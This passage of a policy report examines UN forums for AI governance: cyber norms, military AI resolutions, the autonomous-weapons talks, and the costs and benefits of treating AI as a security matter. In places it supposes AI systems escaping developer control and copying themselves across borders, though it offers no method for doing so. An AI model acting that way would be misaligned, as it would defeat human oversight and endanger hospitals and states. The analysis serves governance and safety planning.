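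The permanent members also disagreed about the law. France, the United Kingdom and the United States hold that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its scale and effects match those of conventional weapons, which would allow the victim to use force in self-defence. China wants this question "handled with prudence", and Russia says there is no consensus on it. Both want a new treaty for cyberspace, while other governments think existing law is adequate and states should focus on following it. Russia pressed for binding agreements again at the Global Mechanism's July session, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by NAMIB, a Russian organisation.

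These disagreements led Estonia, which had called the June debate, to abandon its draft presidential statement in 2021. The draft expressed concern about malicious cyber activity, recognised the Assembly's work and noted that existing international law applied. Members generally supported its aims, but some feared that a Council text would interfere with the talks in the Assembly, and the paragraph on international law remained in dispute to the end.

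The disagreement over that paragraph is odd, because every Council member had accepted the same basic principle in the Assembly's working group that March. The principle was probably harder to repeat in the Council because the Council can impose sanctions and authorise force. At the June debate, Germany had suggested that sanctions could deter malicious cyber activity, and Russia had warned that treating international law as applying automatically would help some states justify sanctions and even force. So although language agreed in the Assembly is useful to the Council, members may still refuse to use it once it could have consequences.

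The Council did address cybersecurity in the context of terrorism. In Resolution 2341 of 2017, on protecting critical infrastructure from terrorist attacks, it called for better preparation and named cybersecurity as part of that work. As of March 2026, no other Council resolution had used the word.

### Military AI follows the same path

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, which is based on the premise that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system. A year later the Assembly adopted a successor, resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5. The United Nations recorded votes against it from Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

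The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution, but it opposed the new one because it saw a risk of moving towards a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution asked only for three days of informal exchanges between states in Geneva and a factual summary by UNODA for the First Committee. States met from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The UN's work on cyber operations began similarly, with governments exchanging views but not deciding what any of them must do.

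Two permanent members voted against resolution 80/58 but could not veto it, which is the Assembly's main advantage over the Council. However, the resolution is not binding, so they do not have to follow it. In the same session, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, but that demand is not binding either.

Autonomous weapons have their own forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2013 the parties agreed to discuss the subject, and they held expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a document of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025). The experts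 could therefore work on the content while governments still disagreed about whether it would be binding.

That approach partly worked. On 4 September 2026 the experts ended their talks by agreeing on basic elements for defining the weapons and their use, according to the Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The parties then had to decide what to do with those elements at a week-long conference in Geneva in November.

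Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a rulebook. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The conference ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Governments had agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

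The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. Both views are reasonable, because after thirteen years governments partly agree on how to describe the weapons but have accepted no new limits on them.

Some observers and former military officials now think states should consider negotiating outside the consensus framework. Governments banned anti-personnel landmines that way in 1997, but China, Russia and the United States never joined the treaty. A similar treaty on frontier AI might be much stronger than anything the Assembly could agree on by consensus, but without the United States and China it would not cover most of the leading developers.

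### What this route could offer on loss of control

The General Assembly's greatest strength here is that norms every state helped to write are harder to dismiss as the work of a few advanced countries. The Assembly could also settle some basic terms, including the common definition of an AI incident that Yoshua Bengio requested in September 2026.

The obvious problem is time. If AI norms took as long as cyber norms did, counting from the Assembly's first AI resolution in March 2024, states would not have a list of voluntary norms until 2041. They will probably move faster, because AI gets far more of their attention than computer security did in 1998, and they created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue within eighteen months of that first resolution. But the main disagreements over cyber operations were about power and law, and more attention did not resolve them.

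The cyber norms also concern the conduct of states. They would help only partly if a private developer lost control of its system:

| Existing cyber norm | How well it fits a loss of control | What an AI version would need to say |
|---|---|---|
| Protect your own critical infrastructure | Well, since good security also helps against a runaway system | Much the same |
| Respond when a state asks for help with malicious activity against its infrastructure | Partly, since a runaway system can do harm without anyone's malice | Help the affected state whatever the cause |
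| Do not knowingly allow internationally wrongful acts from your territory | Poorly, since the term generally means acts for which a state is responsible, and the host may not know what the system is doing | Supervise developers and make sure they can stop their systems |
| Do not damage another state's critical infrastructure in breach of international law | Poorly, since the government has ordered nothing | Do not allow anyone to run a system that its developer cannot reliably stop |

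In the hypothetical hospital emergency, the norm on assistance would be the most useful today. The four affected governments could cite it in their first call to the host state, which would find it awkward to argue that the norm did not apply because nobody had meant any harm. The duties in the last two rows are much more demanding, because host states would have to regulate their own companies before anything had gone wrong. These are the duties that Washington and Beijing would be least likely to accept, even in a voluntary text.

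The Global Mechanism is a possible place to start. Its predecessor had no mandate to discuss AI, but EU Cyber Direct expects the subject to take up part of the new body's agenda. The Mechanism's first chair also co-chairs the Global Dialogue, which could help because the Mechanism deals with state behaviour and the Dialogue with civilian AI. It is more worrying that a single government could keep an AI company or an independent evaluator out of the Mechanism.

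Small arms are a more encouraging example of the Assembly and the Council sharing a subject. The Council first debated them in 1999, and in 2001 states agreed on a programme of action at a conference that the Assembly had called. The programme covered national rules, stockpiles and weapons tracing, and committed governments to cooperate on the Council's arms embargoes. The Council did not adopt a general resolution on small arms until 2013, but it dealt with them in particular wars through embargoes, sanctions experts and peacekeeping mandates.

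With AI, the Assembly could similarly define a serious incident and the help that states should give, and the Council could order states to follow those terms in a particular emergency. This would answer much of the objection to Council legislation, because the fifteen Council members would be applying standards that all 193 UN members had discussed. But the Council imposed its arms embargoes on countries without a veto, and a permanent member could block an order against itself.

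## What is gained and lost by treating AI as a security matter

Many of the governments that prefer the General Assembly to the Council want more say over the rules. Some also worry about the effects of treating a subject as a security threat, which researchers call securitization. Research on the securitization of AI and of AIDS gives some idea of how it could affect the response to loss of control.

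### How an issue becomes a security matter

The theory comes mainly from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In their account, a speaker with some authority says that something valuable is in mortal danger and that ordinary politics cannot save it. The thing in danger is traditionally the state, but it can be as large as humanity. The speaker asks an audience to accept exceptional measures it would normally refuse, such as secrecy or emergency powers.

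Making this claim is only a "securitizing move". Rushton (2009), in *HIV/AIDS and Security in the UN System*, quotes the book's rule that a move succeeds "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". The book requires enough acceptance of the danger that a government could justify exceptional measures, but it does not require anyone to take them.

Critics have long complained that securitization theory makes the audience's acceptance decisive but gives little guidance on whose acceptance counts or how to recognise it. Rushton, who works within the theory, concedes that identifying when securitization has succeeded is "no easy task" and treats it as a matter of degree. The problem is serious in the Council, where ambassadors read out instructions from their capitals. A government's votes and spending are better evidence of what it has accepted than its speeches.

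Securitization theory cannot be used to judge whether a danger is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a successful securitization shows only that the speaker was persuasive. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how likely a catastrophe is, and the theory does not help resolve it.

Later scholars distinguished threats from risks. A threat usually has an enemy behind it and calls for defence, while a risk is a set of conditions that could lead to harm, which governments manage with precautions and safety margins. Loss of control is much closer to a risk, because there may be no enemy. But Article 39, which governs the Council's strongest powers, uses the less suitable language of threats.

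### Who makes the claim, and who has accepted it

Most of the people who have told the Council that AI endangers humanity were invited speakers: Yi Zeng in 2023, Yoshua Bengio in 2025, and Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in 2026. Guterres has also called AI an existential threat, though mostly outside the Council. Some of these speakers meant human extinction, and others meant that people could lose control over their own future.

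Council members have more often said that AI endangers states, or civilians in wars. The official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), shows exceptions as early as July 2023. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted to stop AI from running away "like a wild horse" and said people must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". Ecuador raised the problem of ensuring that AI would "serve us rather than destroy us". But Zhang asked for risk warnings and evaluation, which are precautions more than emergency measures, and he suggested that the Council itself study AI in conflicts.

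Other speeches had the urgency of a securitizing move but did not present AI as a threat to survival. In *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, Lammy told the Council in September 2025 that there was "an urgency to this debate" and described AI as "a lightning strike of change", but he expected superintelligence to work for people.

The Council's fifteen members, especially the five with vetoes, are the most important audience for Council action, and they have heard the claim. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the Digital Watch Observatory counted 39 speeches that mentioned AI in the General Assembly's 2023 General Debate, up from two in 2017. By 2026 the number had reached 128.

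These counts measure attention rather than acceptance. Many of the 2023 speeches were about developing AI on ethical principles. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a collection of the relevant passages, finds attitudes ranging from support for serious global action, as in the British and Israeli speeches, to complete dismissal by Malta. Two months earlier, Malta had told the Council that misuse of AI or its unintended consequences could threaten international peace. A government can apparently accept that AI is a security problem and still dismiss talk of extinction.

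There have so far been securitizing moves at the UN but no completed securitization. The Council has adopted no resolution on AI, found no threat to the peace and created no agenda item. Under the 1998 book's definition, securitization requires only enough acceptance to make exceptional measures possible, but they are not possible in the Council while the United States rejects them. The best argument that securitization is complete is that France, the United Kingdom and Liberia seemed largely persuaded by September 2026, but this partial acceptance does not meet the book's threshold.

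The conclusion would be wrong about some national audiences. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips on national security grounds, and many American politicians accept this as necessary. Those restrictions address the danger that a rival will get ahead, which is very different from the one Bengio described to the Council.

### What studies of official language have found

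Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined this difference in 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

Government texts fell broadly into two groups. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up about 20 per cent of all codings and "militarization" under 2 per cent. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up about 3 per cent and "militarization" 11 per cent. That report mentioned China 696 times. Most of the scientific and technical texts presented AI as a danger to humanity as a whole.

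The sample is small, entirely American and older than the incidents of 2026, so it cannot show how governments in general talk about AI. It does suggest that which office writes a text affects how the text describes the danger. If defence ministries write more of their governments' speeches to the Council, those speeches will probably focus more on rivals.

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), in *Framing AI at the UN*, studied 794 documents containing speeches by Chinese diplomats at the UN in 2024 and 2025. They coded passages by theme and counted which themes shared a passage with AI:

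| Theme | Share of all coded passages | Share of AI's links with other themes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 33% | 40% |
| Society | 23% | 9% |
| Security | 23% | 13% |
| Governance | 8% | 29% |
| Economy | 7% | 7% |
| Hegemony and the West | 3% | 2% |

China's diplomats often talked about security, but less when the subject was AI, which they linked much more closely to development and rule-making. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło think China deliberately keeps its principles vague, which limits outside scrutiny and leaves it free to set its own domestic policies. They also note that it avoids surveillance practices and enforcement. China's preference for development over security is therefore not a sign that it would accept stronger oversight in another forum.

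The two studies use different categories, so they cannot be compared directly. Still, Washington and Beijing would enter a Council debate on AI as a threat with quite different ideas of the subject.

### What a security label can bring

The most obvious benefit is attention from powerful people. Writing about AIDS in 2003, the scholar Dennis Altman argued that a single ministry, often a weak one, usually handles a health issue, whereas a security issue moves far up a government's agenda. AI often belongs to a ministry for science or digital affairs. The Council has already brought it to the attention of a South Korean president and several foreign ministers, who can commit their governments to much more than a science or digital minister can.

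Treating AI as a security matter can also lead a government to act before other governments agree to do the same. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that fears AI-designed biological weapons and makes its developers limit what their models can do in biology. The state would be protecting itself, but other countries would be safer too. They point out that states first gave up biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security and only later negotiated the 1972 convention. The same could happen with loss of control, since the country that hosts a runaway system may be its first victim.

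The Security Council's binding power is an advantage only for some measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that requiring developers to report their training and test results is ordinary regulation, like the rules for medicines and aircraft. They think governments would probably need a security case before they let a national or international agency register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. By that reasoning, governments could require incident reports without calling AI a threat to anyone's survival. An order to shut down servers in several countries within hours would be much harder to justify as ordinary regulation.

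Treating AI as a security matter can make a Council meeting more urgent, but it does less to speed up the Council's response. The Council took months to respond to COVID-19, even though every permanent member was dealing with the disease at home.

### What it can cost

Secrecy would be especially damaging when the risk is loss of control over AI, because the Scientific Panel and other outsiders already depend on what companies choose to disclose. If governments put frontier laboratories under the military, the Panel's mandate would bar it from studying them at all. Governments may have good reason, though, to withhold details of a software flaw until someone fixes it.

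A military framing also changes how governments respond to the danger. If a government thinks the worst outcome is a rival building powerful AI first, slowing down looks reckless. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence faster. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe a more extreme possibility, in which a government bombs a rival's data centres to stop the rival from gaining a permanent lead.

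The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that attempts to protect humanity as a whole usually fail because states present global dangers as matters of national security. Their actions then often make the danger worse, according to *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that summarises his finding. This is a serious warning for the Council, whose permanent members include the main rivals in AI. But national fears can sometimes lead to common rules, as the convention on biological weapons shows.

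Those who speak for humanity also gain power over it. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, criticise Sears's own proposal for a policy centred on human survival. They fear that a "global security elite" would decide what humanity needs and present its own interests as everyone's. As an example of where such thinking can lead, they cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance to prevent catastrophic inventions. Their argument is theoretical, but it clearly applies to the Council, where the permanent members hold vetoes.

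Treating AI as a security matter could also draw attention away from rights and development. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, reports that during the Council's 2025 debate, developing countries repeatedly said they feared being left behind. She thinks rules written mainly in rich countries might not meet their needs. Treating access to chips mostly as a security risk would deepen that fear.

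### What happened when AIDS became a security issue

AIDS offers evidence for both sides. Peter Piot, who led the UN's AIDS programme, told the Council in 2005 that its resolution on the disease had transformed how the world saw AIDS. He had helped bring the subject to the Council, so he was not a neutral judge. But Stefan Elbe, in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), also accepted that the security framing could raise awareness and money.

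Elbe warned that describing AIDS in security language could move the response from civil society to military and intelligence bodies, which can override the liberties of people living with HIV. It could also let states put soldiers and elites first when spending on AIDS. The Council's focus on peacekeepers partly fits this worry. An AI equivalent would be a government that secured its military networks first and left hospitals to secure their own.

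Rushton doubts that the securitization of AIDS ever fully succeeded. The American ambassador, Richard Holbrooke, reportedly had to overcome Russian and Chinese opposition to the first meeting, and both countries' representatives sat through it in silence. Scepticism in the Council seems to have grown afterwards. Some advocates had predicted that AIDS would make armies crumble and states collapse, but other researchers often found the evidence for such claims weak. Anyone who tells the Council that an AI catastrophe is imminent also risks making members more sceptical if the evidence turns out to be weak.

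Rushton found that security remained a minor theme elsewhere in the UN. The AIDS programme used other arguments more often, and the General Assembly's special session on AIDS in 2001, a year after the Council's resolution, included strikingly little talk of security. Treating AIDS as a security issue therefore probably did less good than Piot suggested and, at least within the UN, less harm than Elbe feared. Rushton's paper is a conference draft and covers only UN bodies. He notes that other research found concrete effects on US policy under President George W. Bush, so the larger effects may be on national governments.

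### Objections, and the case for two tracks

Brazil made the clearest objection to the security framing in July 2023. Its ambassador said that AI had developed mostly for civilian use, unlike many technologies that matter for security. He thought it was too early to treat AI mainly as a matter of peace and security, and preferred the General Assembly for long-term discussion. Ghana said that developing principles for AI should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", because all UN members had an equal stake.

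Neither country wanted the Council to ignore AI, and the breaches of 2026 are the kind of incident Brazil thought the Council should be ready to respond to. At the same meeting, Switzerland made the sensible suggestion that the Council monitor threats to peace, guided by the Assembly's work on the law.

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face warned the Council against fear-based narratives, Xinhua reported. Disarmament groups could repeat their complaints about Resolution 1540 if the permanent members drafted an AI resolution among themselves.

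Supporters of a Council role can reply that a security track need not replace a rights track. The UN's response to AIDS supports this argument, since the health and development work continued. The Human Rights Council also adopted its AI resolution less than two weeks after the Security Council's September 2026 meeting. Pytlak notes that the four countries behind the December 2025 statement insisted that AI use must comply with human rights law.

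This reply is convincing as long as the two tracks can use the same evidence. A human-rights expert cannot assess an incident if security agencies have classified the logs. The two tracks may also compete for money, and the human-rights bodies are already short of it. A Council resolution could reduce the secrecy by requiring governments to publish incident reports once it is safe.

The Council could also use the "security" label sparingly. Selgelid and Enemark, in *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics*, warn that the word loses its force if people use it too loosely, and they consider limiting it to diseases that spread rapidly. A similar limit for AI would cover a system copying itself across borders, but not ordinary products or a gradual loss of control, which the Institute for Security and Technology considers more likely.

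### Signs that the framing is doing harm

Some of the damage would be visible from outside government:

- **Incident reports disappear.** Governments may delay a report while engineers fix a flaw. It is a bad sign if the report never comes out, or if the Scientific Panel's briefs start to contain less detail than the one on Hugging Face.
- **Speeches name rivals more often than failures.** Anyone can repeat the count that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells made and see whether "adversary" is replacing "regulation" in official texts.
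- **Governments cite the danger as a reason to go faster.** A crash programme to build more capable systems, with no matching work on controlling them, would increase the risk that justified it.
- **The rules fall mainly on countries without frontier developers.** Chip controls and surveillance would spread while the laboratories most likely to lose control of a system stayed exempt.
- **Emergency measures outlast the emergency.** A shutdown order should end when engineers have removed the last copy of the system. If it becomes a permanent power to block networks, governments can use it against their critics.
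- **Rights and development bodies lose access.** They might no longer get invitations to brief the Council, or their AI budgets might shrink as security budgets grow. The second change would be harder to interpret, because the UN is cutting spending for other reasons too.
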